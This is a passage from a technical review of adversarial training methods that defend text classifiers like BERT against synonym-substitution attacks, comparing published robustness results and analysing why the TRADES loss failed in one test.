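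*Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to pre-training and called it ALUM. Liu and colleagues used a KL weight of 10 in pre-training and 1 in fine-tuning. In pre-training, BERT learns to fill in hidden words, and several words may fit the same gap equally well. Cross-entropy treats only the hidden word as correct, but a consistency term does not penalise the alternatives. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is why the KL version worked better for them than conventional adversarial training. BERT reached 85.8% accuracy on MNLI after ALUM pre-training and 85.0% after ordinary pre-training that took about as long.

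Liu and colleagues aimed to improve robustness as well as generalisation, and reported large gains on ANLI, Adversarial SQuAD and HellaSwag. These are fixed collections of difficult questions, so good results on them don't show that a model can withstand a search for synonyms that make it fail. SMART and ALUM also change each entry of an embedding by at most 0.00001. For BERT's 768-entry vectors, that is a Euclidean distance of at most 0.00028, which is far too short to reach a synonym.

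Even for generalisation, the benefit depends on the task. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation*, found that SMART raised BERT's accuracy from 84.3% to 85.6% on MNLI but lowered it from 65.3% to 63.3% on RACE, a reading comprehension test. Across five harder tasks, the average was 56.2 with SMART and 56.3 without it. They used a larger radius of 0.1. With ordinary adversarial training, they found that the perturbations on some tasks mainly fooled the final classifier and barely changed the representation that BERT passed to it. Adding a term that directly attacks this representation raised the average to 58.3.

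### Bounding sensitivity instead of searching a region

More recent work has tried to avoid the search. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, calculate an upper limit $M_{ij}$ on how fast output $i$ can change with input number $j$, anywhere in the range of inputs. If a substitution changes the inputs by $\delta$, output $i$ can change by at most

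$$\sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j|$$

With limits of 0.5 and 0.2, moving from (0, 0) to the synonym at (0.8, 0.3) could change the output by at most $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.46$. The matrix of limits is called a growth bound matrix, and training minimises a weighted sum of the clean cross-entropy and all the matrix's entries. Training a Bi-LSTM on IMDB took 25 seconds per epoch with this method, compared with almost five minutes with IBP.

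On IMDB, Bouri and Saoud's Bi-LSTM had 89.6% accuracy on clean text and 76.8% under PWWS, compared with 84.3% and 74.2% for ASCC-defense. This is some evidence against the argument that a defence must model the synonyms closely. For a CNN, the limits depend only on the network's filter weights and not on any synonym list, yet the CNN also did slightly better than ASCC-defense under PWWS. However, the table leaves out the triplet loss of Yang and colleagues, which had higher accuracy under PWWS than the growth bound matrix on both types of network. The table's IMDB figures for the older defences match those that Yang and colleagues published in 2022. On BERT under TextFooler, which draws on different synonym lists, Bouri and Saoud report 90.6% accuracy for their method and 19.4% for ASCC-defense.

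Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, added limits on the second derivatives, which measure how quickly the sensitivity changes. Their formula adds a positive term to a bound that already holds without it, so the resulting guarantee is looser, although they describe it as tighter. The extra penalty may still make the network smoother in practice. They report accuracy under attack of up to 90.7% on Yahoo! Answers, a gain of 23.4 points over the growth bound matrix.

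That figure counts only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack. On the same dataset, the CNN's clean accuracy was just 63.3%. Multiplying the two accuracies gives an estimate of the share of all texts that the model still gets right under PWWS:

| Network and dataset | Clean | PWWS, as reported | PWWS, share of all texts | ASCC-defense, PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, IMDB | 79.4% | 80.3% | 63.8% | 74.0% |
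| Bi-LSTM, IMDB | 88.4% | 86.1% | 76.1% | 74.2% |
| CNN, Yahoo! Answers | 63.3% | 88.6% | 56.1% | 58.4% |
| Bi-LSTM, Yahoo! Answers | 66.4% | 88.0% | 58.4% | 61.7% |

If the figures for ASCC-defense count all texts, as accuracy under attack usually does, the newer method is ahead in only one of the four cases.

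## The view that the search for attacks matters most

Researchers who study the training attack argue that a defence works on text when training exposes the model to harmful enough inputs, and that the choice of loss for those inputs matters less. Their evidence concerns how far the attack may move the embeddings, how many steps it takes, and how often the trainer generates new examples as the weights change. On this view, norm balls around embeddings gave poor results in many earlier tests because they were tiny. Altinisik and colleagues, for example, used a radius of 0.003.

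### A benchmark with limits on the attacker

Li and colleagues tested eleven defences on BERT under the same attacks because earlier papers had set such different limits on attackers that their results couldn't be compared directly. They limited attackers to 50 synonyms per word because longer lists hardly lowered the accuracy of undefended BERT further. The similarity score between the original and altered texts had to be at least 0.84. An attacker could query the model 50 times for each word in the text, or about 2,200 times for an average AG's News item. The defences were not allowed to use the attackers' synonym lists.

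They attacked 1,000 texts from each dataset. Each cell gives accuracy on clean text, under TextFooler and under BERT-Attack, in per cent:

| Training method | AG's News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5, 19.1, 27.2 | 92.1, 10.3, 5.8 |
| Attacked texts added to the training data | 94.4, 38.6, 42.9 | 91.9, 19.0, 7.4 |
| PGD on embeddings | 94.7, 24.8, 39.4 | 93.2, 26.0, 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7, 31.6, 43.9 | 93.0, 29.4, 21.7 |
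| ASCC-defense | 92.3, 28.2, 32.7 | 87.8, 19.4, 11.0 |
| DNE | 93.9, 28.7, 42.4 | 90.4, 28.0, 27.0 |
| SAFER | 94.3, 31.8, 39.3 | 91.5, 39.5, 38.5 |
| RanMASK | 91.7, 37.9, 49.5 | 92.3, 22.0, 36.0 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1, 51.5, 41.8 | 93.2, 45.3, 39.9 |

RanMASK averages the model's predictions over many copies of the input, each with random words hidden. FreeLB++ is Li and colleagues' own modification of an older method, FreeLB. It did best under TextFooler on both datasets and did not reduce clean accuracy. However, it was 7.7 points behind RanMASK and no better than FreeLB under BERT-Attack on AG's News.

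### What FreeLB++ changed

*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) added small perturbations to word embeddings to improve ordinary accuracy. PGD training updates the weights using only the last point the search reaches, whereas FreeLB averages the gradients from all the points along the way and makes one update. This is roughly like training on a larger batch with examples at several distances from the text. *FreeLB* reports that this raised BERT's average score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4.

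FreeLB++ follows the same procedure but never projects the perturbation back into a norm ball. It takes 30 steps on AG's News and 10 on IMDB. With $g$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings, each step is

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \alpha\,\frac{g(\delta_t)}{\lVert g(\delta_t)\rVert}$$

Dividing the gradient by its length makes every step $\alpha$ long. After $t$ steps, the perturbation can have grown by at most $t\alpha$, and only if all the steps point the same way. The number of steps therefore limits the distance even without a norm ball. With a step size of 0.03, the default in the library that Li and colleagues released, five steps can cover 0.15 and thirty can cover 0.9, so a radius of 1 would have no effect in either case.

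Li and colleagues varied the radius on AG's News. These are the accuracies under TextFooler and BERT-Attack, in per cent:

| Radius | PGD | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21.8, 31.5 | 30.5, 43.6 |
| 0.1 | 43.6, 45.1 | 36.1, 40.0 |
| 1 | 45.2, 45.3 | 45.8, 42.5 |
| No limit | 45.2, 45.3 | 45.8, 42.5 |

Raising the radius from 0.01 to 0.1 doubled PGD's accuracy under TextFooler. At a radius of 1, PGD and FreeLB were within 0.6 points of each other, so the radius mattered far more than how the two methods combine their gradients. But both train on cross-entropy, so the comparison doesn't show how a consistency term would have performed. The larger radius also didn't help FreeLB under BERT-Attack.

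These distances apply to a whole text. A perturbation of length 0.9 spread evenly over 44 words moves each embedding by only 0.14, while the average distance between two word embeddings in BERT is 1.48. The search therefore seldom reaches the embedding of a synonym. It probably helps by making the model less sensitive to changes in the most harmful directions, and some of that effect must extend beyond the points searched.

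More steps eventually stopped helping. Robustness peaked at about 30 steps for FreeLB++ and 10 for PGD without a norm ball, while clean accuracy peaked at 5 for both. Li and colleagues suggest that more distant points no longer resemble the original text. Each additional step makes the search more careful and also lets it go farther from the original text, so their experiment can't separate the two effects.

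### Fresh attacks and better searches

In *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, Ivgi and Berant (2021) isolated the effect of the search more cleanly by keeping the loss and the permitted synonyms the same throughout. In "offline" training, they attacked a finished model once and trained a new model on the original and altered texts. In "online" training, half of every batch consisted of texts altered to attack the model's current weights.

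They also compared searches. TextFooler is greedy, so it can't undo a swap that leads nowhere. Their own best-first search keeps a ranked list of partly altered texts and can go back to an earlier one. The random method, when used online, tries 1,000 random combinations of synonyms and keeps the most harmful. Offline, it simply adds 12 random versions of each text without consulting a model. These are BERT's accuracies on IMDB, counting a text as correct only if both TextFooler and best-first search failed to fool the model:

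| Search used in training | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 49.0% | 67.4% |
| Random | 60.1% | 68.5% |
| Best-first | 54.3% | 78.9% |

Ordinary training reached 41.2% and FreeLB 62.5%. The test included best-first search, so it may have favoured models trained against that search. Under a genetic search that none of the models had trained on, online best-first training still beat the offline version, 81.9% to 64.1%. But its lead over online random sampling shrank from 10.4 points to 2.3. So the evidence is stronger for generating new attacks during training than for using a cleverer search.

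Online best-first training took 271 times as long as ordinary training, and it was less useful on short texts. On SST-2, a set of single sentences from film reviews, it scored 85.3%, compared with 84.6% for the offline version. There was much less to search, because an SST-2 sentence had about 28 permitted versions on average, while an IMDB review had about $2 \times 10^{64}$.

Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, made the search for attacks faster with a method called A2T. TextFooler deletes each word in turn to measure its importance, while A2T ranks all the words with one gradient computation. A2T then tries each word's 20 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings and uses a small language model to check that the meaning has stayed similar. In their timing test, it took 5,988 seconds, compared with 17,268 for TextFooler. A2T generates new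 examples before each epoch for only part of the training set. It gives equal weight to clean and adversarial cross-entropy, which is the same loss as "standard" training in the 2021 test.

The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against BERT before and after A2T training, so lower is better:

| Attack | IMDB | MR (short reviews) | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T's own | 42.9 → 12.7 | 20.9 → 13.2 | 25.4 → 11.5 | 53.3 → 15.6 |
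| TextFooler | 85.0 → 66.0 | 91.6 → 90.6 | 55.9 → 57.9 | 97.5 → 92.2 |
| PWWS | 87.5 → 70.9 | 82.1 → 80.4 | 67.9 → 65.4 | 98.5 → 97.5 |

A2T gave good protection against its own attack, which may change at most 10% of the words. It helped substantially against TextFooler and PWWS only on IMDB. Attacking a larger share of the training texts did not reliably make the model more robust. Yoo and Qi also found that A2T training brought BERT's representations of original and attacked texts closer together, so cross-entropy alone produced some of the similarity that a consistency term is meant to enforce.

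### When attacker and defender use different synonyms

Methods that perturb embeddings freely don't need a synonym list. Li and colleagues consider this an important advantage, because a defender can't control which synonyms an attacker uses. They tested three defences that do rely on lists, including ASCC-defense, which trains on the convex hull of each word's synonyms. The attackers took their synonyms from counter-fitted embeddings. The defenders used either the same list or one from ordinary GloVe embeddings. These are the accuracies under TextFooler on AG's News:

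| Defence | Same list | Different lists |
|---|---|---|
| ASCC-defense | 39.0% | 28.2% |
| DNE | 44.9% | 28.7% |
| SAFER | 46.6% | 31.8% |

With different lists, each defence lost more than half of its advantage over ordinary training, which scored 19.1%. Even with the same list, none matched FreeLB++, which scored 51.5%.

But the defences still scored at least nine points higher than ordinary training, so the protection extended to some unfamiliar synonyms. For words in both lists, the attackers' list contained 73% of the defenders' synonyms. The share of the attackers' synonyms that the defenders had trained on matters more for protection, and it could be quite different.

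The ordinary GloVe list was probably also worse, because without counter-fitting it can include antonyms. A defence built on it may therefore learn to ignore some changes that reverse the meaning. A deployed defence could use counter-fitted embeddings or combine several lists, and might then lose less than this test suggests.

Ivgi and Berant instead tried to define which substitutions preserve meaning. They excluded swaps that changed a word's part of speech, made the text much less predictable to the language model GPT-2, or changed its meaning according to a sentence encoder. Graduate students then labelled 98% of the original IMDB reviews correctly and 96% of the attacked ones. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, their accuracy fell from 89% to 83.5%. If a list captures most of the valid synonyms, a defender can reasonably train on it, because attacks that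 go beyond it will often change the meaning. In one example they found, TextFooler replaced "compelling" with "unconvincing" in a film review. But any such list will omit some valid synonyms, and an attacker can look for those.

### Whether too many steps do harm

Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Improving Robustness of Language Models from a Geometry-aware Perspective* that a long search can push examples too far across the boundary between classes. They attacked a BERT model on SST-2 with word substitutions and trained a new model on the altered sentences alone. The new model fitted its training data almost perfectly but had only about 15% accuracy on clean sentences. They then restored the last word changed in each sentence, which returned the sentence to the correct side of the first model's boundary. A model trained on these "friendly" examples had about 93% accuracy on clean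 sentences.

The 15% accuracy is far below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. This is probably because the first model misclassifies every successfully altered sentence, so a new model can fit those sentences by learning to give the opposite of the first model's answer. Reversing every answer of a model with 92.4% accuracy would give 7.6% accuracy. The experiment shows the danger of training only on old adversarial examples. It provides little evidence about the number of steps in ordinary adversarial training, where clean texts and new attacks make this shortcut much less useful.

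Their tests of FreeLB++ address the number of steps directly. Each cell gives accuracy on clean text and under TextFooler, in per cent:

| Steps | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.3, 41.9 | 92.1, 39.5 |
| 30 | 93.4, 45.6 | 92.3, 49.8 |
| 50 | 92.0, 45.5 | 92.3, 50.2 |

Going from 30 to 50 steps used more computation but hardly changed robustness. It lowered clean accuracy on SST-2 by 1.4 points, or 12 of the 872 test sentences, and had no effect on IMDB.

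The friendly examples were still useful as starting points. Zhu, Gu and colleagues generated them once, added them to the original training set, and took a single gradient step from each text, recomputing the steps throughout training. This gave 45.8% accuracy under TextFooler on SST-2 and 58.3% on IMDB. The IMDB result is 8.1 points higher than FreeLB++ achieved with 50 steps. A friendly example contains real word swaps, so it can be much further from the original text than a few gradient steps would reach.

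### One step and more epochs

Yang, Liu and He (2025), in *Synonym-unaware Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, went further and used a single step for every text. Their method, FAT, starts from a small random perturbation in the direction it found for the same text in the previous epoch, then takes one step of length 0.2. They had noticed that one-step and multi-step perturbations agreed in sign on more than 90% of the embedding values, and that perturbations from consecutive epochs agreed on 77% to 97%.

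PGD with five steps needs six gradient computations per text in each epoch, five for the search and one to update the weights. FAT needs two, so 30 epochs of FAT involve as many gradient computations as 10 epochs of PGD. These are BERT's accuracies under TextFooler:

| Training method | AG's News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.5% | 24.5% |
| PGD, 10 epochs | 37.2% | 26.3% |
| FAT, 10 epochs | 37.1% | 37.8% |
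| FAT, 30 epochs | 62.3% | 70.8% |

On AG's News, one-step FAT did as well as five-step PGD when both trained for 10 epochs, and another 20 epochs of FAT added 25 points. Yang, Liu and He took the figures for ordinary training and PGD from an earlier paper, so small differences from FAT could reflect the set-up. But they also ran PGD themselves for 30 epochs on IMDB, and it came close to FAT. These results suggest that the length of training matters more than a careful search within a small region. Longer steps didn't always help either, since FAT was about equally robust with step lengths from 0.1 to 0.4 and did worse near 1.

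*Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Liu and He, 2024), an earlier version of the work, complicates the argument for fresh attacks because one of its variants reuses each perturbation for several epochs with little loss of robustness. This is compatible with the results of Ivgi and Berant. Their offline examples came from a different model and never changed, whereas perturbations that are a few epochs old may still work well enough on the model being trained.

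TextFooler may also overstate FAT's robustness. Under GBDA, an attack that uses the model's gradients, FAT's accuracy on AG's News was 26.5%, though this was still above the 0.4% for ordinary training.

### A benchmark where PGD barely helped

*Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) reports much less encouraging results. It tests defences that need no synonym list, covering six datasets and using the full test set for each classification task. With BERT on SST-2, PGD raised accuracy under TextFooler only from 6.59% to 8.73%, a gain of 39 sentences out of 1,821. PGD did better on the short reviews of MR, where accuracy rose from 3.94% to 12.85%. With DeBERTa, a newer language model, the gain on SST-2 was 0.16 points.

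The short reach of the search may explain part of the result, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Wang and Lin used five steps of 0.03, which can cover only 0.15, so their search could never reach its radius limit of 1. FreeLB++ could cover 0.9 with 30 steps of the same size. But PGD gained most of its robustness on AG's News at a radius of 0.1, and FAT worked well with a step of 0.2.

Wang and Lin also gave attackers more freedom by running TextFooler with its default settings, which don't limit the share of words it may change. Li and colleagues set a limit of 30% on AG's News. On SST-2, Zhu, Gu and colleagues allowed changes to only 15% of the words. Undefended BERT then kept 32.8% accuracy under TextFooler, and FreeLB added 9.9 points, compared with 6.59% and 2.0 points in Wang and Lin's benchmark. A2T's results on MR fit this pattern, since training on real synonyms also did almost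 nothing against TextFooler there. When an attacker can rewrite most of a short sentence, moderate gains in robustness may not show up in the score.

The amount of training differed even more. Wang and Lin trained for four epochs on 6,920 SST-2 sentences, so the model processed about 28,000 examples. Zhu, Gu and colleagues trained for ten epochs on a larger version of the dataset with 67,349 texts, or about 673,000 examples in total. In the FAT experiments, robustness kept improving long after clean accuracy had levelled off. Wang and Lin also chose the learning rate by clean accuracy, which may not produce the most robust model.

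No experiment has changed these settings one at a time, so their separate effects are uncertain. The attackers' freedom probably explains most of the low scores, and the short training plausibly explains the small gains. Wang and Lin's best results came from methods that don't search for attacks. Training BERT with a high softmax temperature, which divides the logits by a constant before computing probabilities, gave 41.63% on SST-2. This challenges the view that search matters most, although changing a model's confidence can also mislead the attacks used to measure its robustness.

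### How separate the search is from the loss

Strengthening the search also changes what the loss penalizes. Zhu, Liu and colleagues, in *Adaptive Adversarial Training for Balancing Model Robustness and Standard Performance*, showed this with a first-order approximation. If each step $\delta_t$ is $\alpha$ times the gradient, the adversarial cross-entropy after $k$ steps is roughly

$$L(x+\delta_1+\dots+\delta_k) \approx L(x) + \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{t=1}^{k}\lVert\delta_t\rVert^2$$

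The first term is the clean cross-entropy. The second penalizes the model's sensitivity and grows with the number and size of the steps. FreeLB averages over the points it visits, so it gives three steps weights of 1, 2/3 and 1/3, for a total of 2. PGD gives each step a weight of 1, for a total of 3. This may be why FreeLB++ benefited from more steps than PGD did.

The approximation assumes small steps, but accuracy in experiments on SST-2 changed in the direction it predicts. A larger PGD step size raised accuracy under attack and lowered clean accuracy, much as a larger $\beta$ does in TRADES. When the step size was too large, training failed to converge.

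This complication didn't arise in the 2021 test, because every loss that used adversarial examples found them with the same search, FGPM. A weak search therefore can't explain why TRADES failed when standard training and ALP succeeded. The lack of a search is a better explanation for CLP's result, since CLP trained without one. MMA and MART fell short by much less than the differences that radius, fresh attacks and longer training made in the BERT experiments.

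## Which part of the tested losses failed

The training attack has been ruled out, so TRADES must have failed in the 2021 test because of its loss or a fault in the run. Comparing the terms in each loss suggests that the cause was the lack of adversarial cross-entropy, but ASCC-defense worked without that term.

### The terms of the 2021 losses

The last column gives accuracy under genetic search, averaged over the three networks:

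| Loss | Clean cross-entropy | Adversarial cross-entropy | Consistency term | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Yes | No | None | 27.3% |
| TRADES | Yes | No | Logit distance, clean to attacked text | 27.3% |
| CLP | Yes | No | Logit distance between two clean texts | 32.8% |
| MMA | On misclassified texts | On the other texts | None | 74.5% |
| MART | No | Yes, boosted | KL divergence | 77.2% |
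| Standard | Half weight | Half weight | None | 81.3% |
| ALP | Half weight | Half weight | Logit distance, clean to attacked text | 87.8% |

All the losses with adversarial cross-entropy protected the classifiers well, and the two without it did not. The logit distance added nothing to ordinary training, but it added 6.5 points to standard adversarial training.

The gap can't be due to ALP also halving the weight on clean cross-entropy, which makes the logit distance count for more. When Wang and colleagues lowered the weight on adversarial cross-entropy to 0.1, the other two terms had almost the same relative weights as in TRADES, yet the CNN had 86.0% accuracy under genetic search, compared with 29.0% with TRADES. Clean accuracy was 91.9% and 92.1%, respectively.

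A term with a weight of 0.1 therefore seems to account for 57 points, which is a surprisingly abrupt change. For the film review whose probabilities go from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), this term adds only 0.09 to the loss, while the logit distance adds 0.54. There may be a real threshold at a weight between 0 and 0.1, but a mistake in the TRADES run would produce the same pattern.

### TRADES and plain adversarial training with the same attack

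The closest existing ablation uses a different model and dataset. *TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned BERT on the film-review sentences of SST-2 and paired one training attack with each of two losses, plain adversarial training and TRADES.

Their attack, TextGrad, assigns each word a probability of being replaced and each candidate replacement a probability of being chosen. It samples real altered sentences from these probabilities, computes gradients on them, and adjusts the probabilities to make an error more likely. The candidates come from a language model's predictions for each position, with antonyms filtered out. The attack ran for five steps during training, and for 20 steps with up to ten restarts during testing.

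These are the accuracies in per cent. BAE-R is another attack that takes its replacements from a language model, and AdvGLUE is a fixed collection of attacked sentences.

| Training method | Clean | TextGrad | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | BAE-R | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1 | 6.0 | 16.0 | 12.6 | 12.5 | 30.6 |
| ASCC-defense | 87.9 | 7.0 | 14.6 | 14.7 | 14.6 | 40.3 |
| TextGrad, plain adversarial training | 80.4 | 50.6 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 41.1 | 53.5 |
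| TextGrad, TRADES | 81.5 | 55.9 | 35.5 | 32.0 | 39.4 | 51.4 |

Averaged over the five tests, TRADES had 42.9% accuracy and plain adversarial training had 41.3%. TRADES was ahead in three tests and behind in two. One of those two was AdvGLUE, where the percentages suggest a set of 144 sentences, so its 2.1-point deficit would be only three sentences. These results are good evidence that TRADES can work with real word swaps, but not that it is the better loss.

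Both TextGrad models lost about 12 points of clean accuracy. One possible reason is that many of the altered sentences no longer meant the same thing. When four people labelled 100 of TextGrad's successful attacks on an undefended BERT, their labels matched the original ones only 43.5% of the time on average.

*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) keeps the TRADES objective and changes the training attack instead, again with BERT on SST-2. It uses five random seeds for each defence. The table shows clean accuracy and the percentage of attacks that succeeded, with the spread across seeds. The Charmer attack edits single characters.

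| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Word attacks that succeeded | Character attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4 | 95.2 | 64.0 |
| TextGrad | 80.9 ± 0.6 | 71.4 ± 3.6 | 67.3 ± 4.9 |
| Charmer | 87.2 ± 1.3 | 95.2 ± 1.2 | 20.3 ± 1.2 |

With the same loss, the word attacks succeeded 71% or 95% of the time, depending on what the model had trained against. This 24-point difference is far larger than the 1.5-point average difference between the two losses in the TextGrad experiment. The 3.6-point spread between seeds suggests that the 1.5-point difference could easily be due to chance.

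ASCC-defense fits this pattern. Hou and colleagues ran it with its usual KL weight of 4 but with five search steps instead of ten, and it did slightly worse than ordinary training under TextFooler. So a TRADES-type loss can fail even with a substantial weight, most likely when attackers use words outside the region it trained on.

### How the failed version differs from ASCC-defense

The version of TRADES in the 2021 test and ASCC-defense both add a consistency term to clean cross-entropy. They differ in almost everything else:

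| | TRADES in the 2021 test | ASCC-defense |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency term | Logit distance | KL divergence |
| Weight | Probably 0.5 | 4 |
| The attack maximises | Cross-entropy | KL divergence, with an entropy penalty |
| The attack stops | At the first misclassification | After ten steps |
| Altered text | Real synonyms | Weighted mixtures of synonyms |
| Word vectors in the altered text | One word at each position | A word and all its synonyms |
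| Data | AG's News | IMDB and SNLI |

The mixtures are unlikely to be decisive, since Dong and colleagues got most of the protection by using real swaps with the KL term. They don't specify whether this version also included adversarial cross-entropy, so the comparison is less clear than it looks. The TextGrad experiment also used real swaps.

The word vectors could matter more, because they provided most of the protection in ASCC-defense. A real swap trains only the vector of the word that appears, not those of all its synonyms, so the vectors might have learned more slowly and weakened TRADES. This is unlikely to have removed all the protection, because ALP worked with the same real swaps, and the vectors that Dong and colleagues learned from real swaps were also protective.

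The quantity that the attack maximises makes little difference on images. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports CIFAR-10 results for both losses with both kinds of attack. Each cell gives accuracy under a strong set of attacks, without and with 500,000 extra training images:

| Training loss | Attack maximises cross-entropy | Attack maximises KL divergence |
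|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 50.80%, 58.41% | 48.53%, 56.89% |
| TRADES | 52.76%, 58.98% | 51.91%, 59.45% |

For TRADES, results with the two attacks differ by less than a point, and neither attack is consistently better. Sournac and colleagues found a difference of about one point with their own loss. The difference could be larger for words than for pixels, but it would have to be far larger to explain a collapse of more than 50 points.

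Stopping the attack at the first misclassification is also an unlikely cause. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) deliberately uses an early-stopped attack with TRADES on images. TextGrad works similarly on text. The part of its objective that maximises a logit margin drops out once the prediction changes, so little pushes a sentence far past the boundary. Hou and colleagues don't say whether they changed this objective for TRADES. If they didn't, their result is direct evidence that TRADES can learn from examples only just across the boundary.

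The choice of dataset is harder to rule out, because nobody seems to have run ASCC-defense and the 2021 version of TRADES on the same dataset. But AG's News can't be unsuitable for adversarial training in general, since standard training and ALP did well on it.

### Logit distance and weight

Logit distance can work as a consistency term, as ALP used it successfully in the same test. On images, *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training* (2020) trains a robust model to match the logits of a second model that is given clean images. Squared distance worked better than KL divergence for matching the logits, and leaving out an extra cross-entropy term on the robust model raised its accuracy under attack by 2.05 points. This method differs from TRADES because it uses a second model, but the result shows that matching logits can transfer robustness without the extra term.

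With a single model, however, the 2021 TRADES formula can work or fail depending on the task. Mosbach and colleagues tested it on images, as ALP without adversarial cross-entropy, and it worked on the two small datasets but failed on Tiny ImageNet.

The KL weight is a more plausible cause of the failure. *SORA* (2026) still uses the weight of 6 originally recommended for TRADES on CIFAR-10. The film review shows how this compares with the 2021 setting and why comparing the weights alone would be misleading.

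The review's positive logit exceeds its negative logit by 1.25 before the attack and falls short of it by 0.22 afterwards. Suppose a gradient step could change the logits directly. For a step size of 1, each term would change these two gaps as follows:

| Term | Weight | Gap on the attacked review | Gap on the clean review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cross-entropy | 1 | 0 | +0.50 |
| Adversarial cross-entropy | 0.1 | +0.11 | 0 |
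| Adversarial cross-entropy | 0.5 | +0.55 | 0 |
| Logit distance | 0.5 | +0.69 | −0.69 |
| KL divergence | 0.5 | +0.30 | −0.24 |
| KL divergence | 4 | +2.40 | −1.88 |
| KL divergence | 6 | +3.60 | −2.82 |

For the attacked review, the KL term in ASCC-defense is about 3.5 times as strong as the logit distance in the 2021 test. The logit distance would need a weight of about 1.75 to match it, which supports the view that its weight in that test was too low.

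But the logit distance at 0.5 is slightly stronger than the adversarial cross-entropy in standard training, which worked. One difference is that adversarial cross-entropy pushes the attacked review directly towards the correct label, while the logit distance pulls the two predictions towards each other. It raises the attacked review's gap by 0.69 and lowers the clean review's gap by the same amount, so it doesn't favour the correct label. In TRADES, only the clean cross-entropy favours the correct label.

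The order in which the loss terms take effect may make this worse. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that clean cross-entropy dominates the TRADES loss in the first epochs on images. An untrained model gives similar predictions for almost every input, so the consistency term has little to penalise. A text classifier could learn to rely on fragile words during this period, and a weak consistency term might not undo that before training ends.

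The calculation would change if Wang and colleagues measured the distance between probabilities instead of logits. Their notation allows either. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) to a clean review and (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) to its attacked version. At a weight of 0.5, a logit distance would raise the attacked review's gap by 0.71, but a probability distance would raise it by only 0.02, because the probabilities barely respond to small changes in the logits. Adversarial cross-entropy at a weight of 0.1 would raise it by 0.20. This could explain why so little adversarial cross-entropy made such a large difference. The explanation is less convincing for examples near the decision boundary, which FGPM tends to produce.

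### Whether gradient masking played a part

Gradient masking is a natural suspicion because the TRADES loss resembles logit pairing, which often caused gradient masking. Li and colleagues point out this resemblance in their study of unstable TRADES runs.

But the TRADES classifiers in the 2021 test did badly even against FGPM, the gradient-based attack they had trained against. They averaged 34.8% accuracy under it, compared with 33.5% for the undefended networks. Genetic search, which doesn't use gradients, lowered average accuracy by a further 7.5 points for TRADES and 6.2 points for the undefended networks. The 1.3-point difference between these drops is too small to suggest gradient masking.

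(The possible sign of masking in CLP, the Bi-LSTM's 89.0% under the Papernot attack, may be a misprint, since another version of Wang and colleagues' table gives 66.0%.)

The failure under FGPM also makes it less likely that TRADES learned to resist only its training attack, since it should then have done well in this test. Instead, it behaved almost exactly like an undefended classifier, both on clean text and under attack. Either the consistency term barely affected what the networks learned, or its effect did not extend beyond the training texts. Wang and colleagues did not report the size of the term at the end of training, which would distinguish between these possibilities.

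### An experiment to separate the causes

Rerunning the experiment on the original CNN would be a good first step because it would take little compute. FGPM took eight seconds to attack 200 AG's News texts on that network, so a pass through all 120,000 training texts would take about 80 minutes. The rerun should reduce the weight on adversarial cross-entropy from 0.1 to 0.01, 0.001 and zero, and separately try logit-distance weights of 0.5, 2 and 5 without adversarial cross-entropy. If TRADES worked at a weight of 0.5, the original result was probably a mistake. If it worked only at higher weights, the original weight was too low.

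The main experiment should use one pre-trained model, such as BERT, one dataset and one synonym set. It would start from the 2021 version of TRADES and change one feature at a time to match ASCC-defense, then start from ASCC-defense and make the same changes in reverse:

- the consistency term, logit distance or KL divergence
- its weight, 0.5 or 4
- what the attack maximises, cross-entropy or KL divergence
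- whether the attack stops at the first misclassification
- whether the altered text contains real synonyms or mixtures

Another version from each starting point would freeze the word vectors. Both starting points matter because the features may interact. In the film-review example, replacing logit distance with KL divergence at a weight of 0.5 weakens the term, so each starting point also needs a version that changes the term and its weight together. Including ordinary training, standard adversarial training and ALP for comparison, there would be 19 versions, or 95 training runs with five seeds each.

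If results varied between seeds with a standard deviation of three points, the difference between two five-seed averages would have a standard error of 1.9 points. Five seeds would then easily be enough to find the cause of a collapse, but not to rank losses that differ by one or two points. The trainer should test every version on the same 1,000 or more texts, using at least one attack that doesn't rely on gradients. They should also choose each version's stopping point by its accuracy under attack on separate texts, and record the consistency term throughout training.

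## Whether the measured robustness of text models is real

Every explanation of why a loss succeeds or fails on text relies on accuracy under synonym attacks, which can understate or overstate a model's robustness. If an attack changes what a text means, a model that changes its answer may be right, but the test counts the change as an error. The test overstates robustness if the model's confidence scores mislead the attacker's search. Both problems could affect ALP's success in the 2021 test.

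### Whether the swaps preserve meaning

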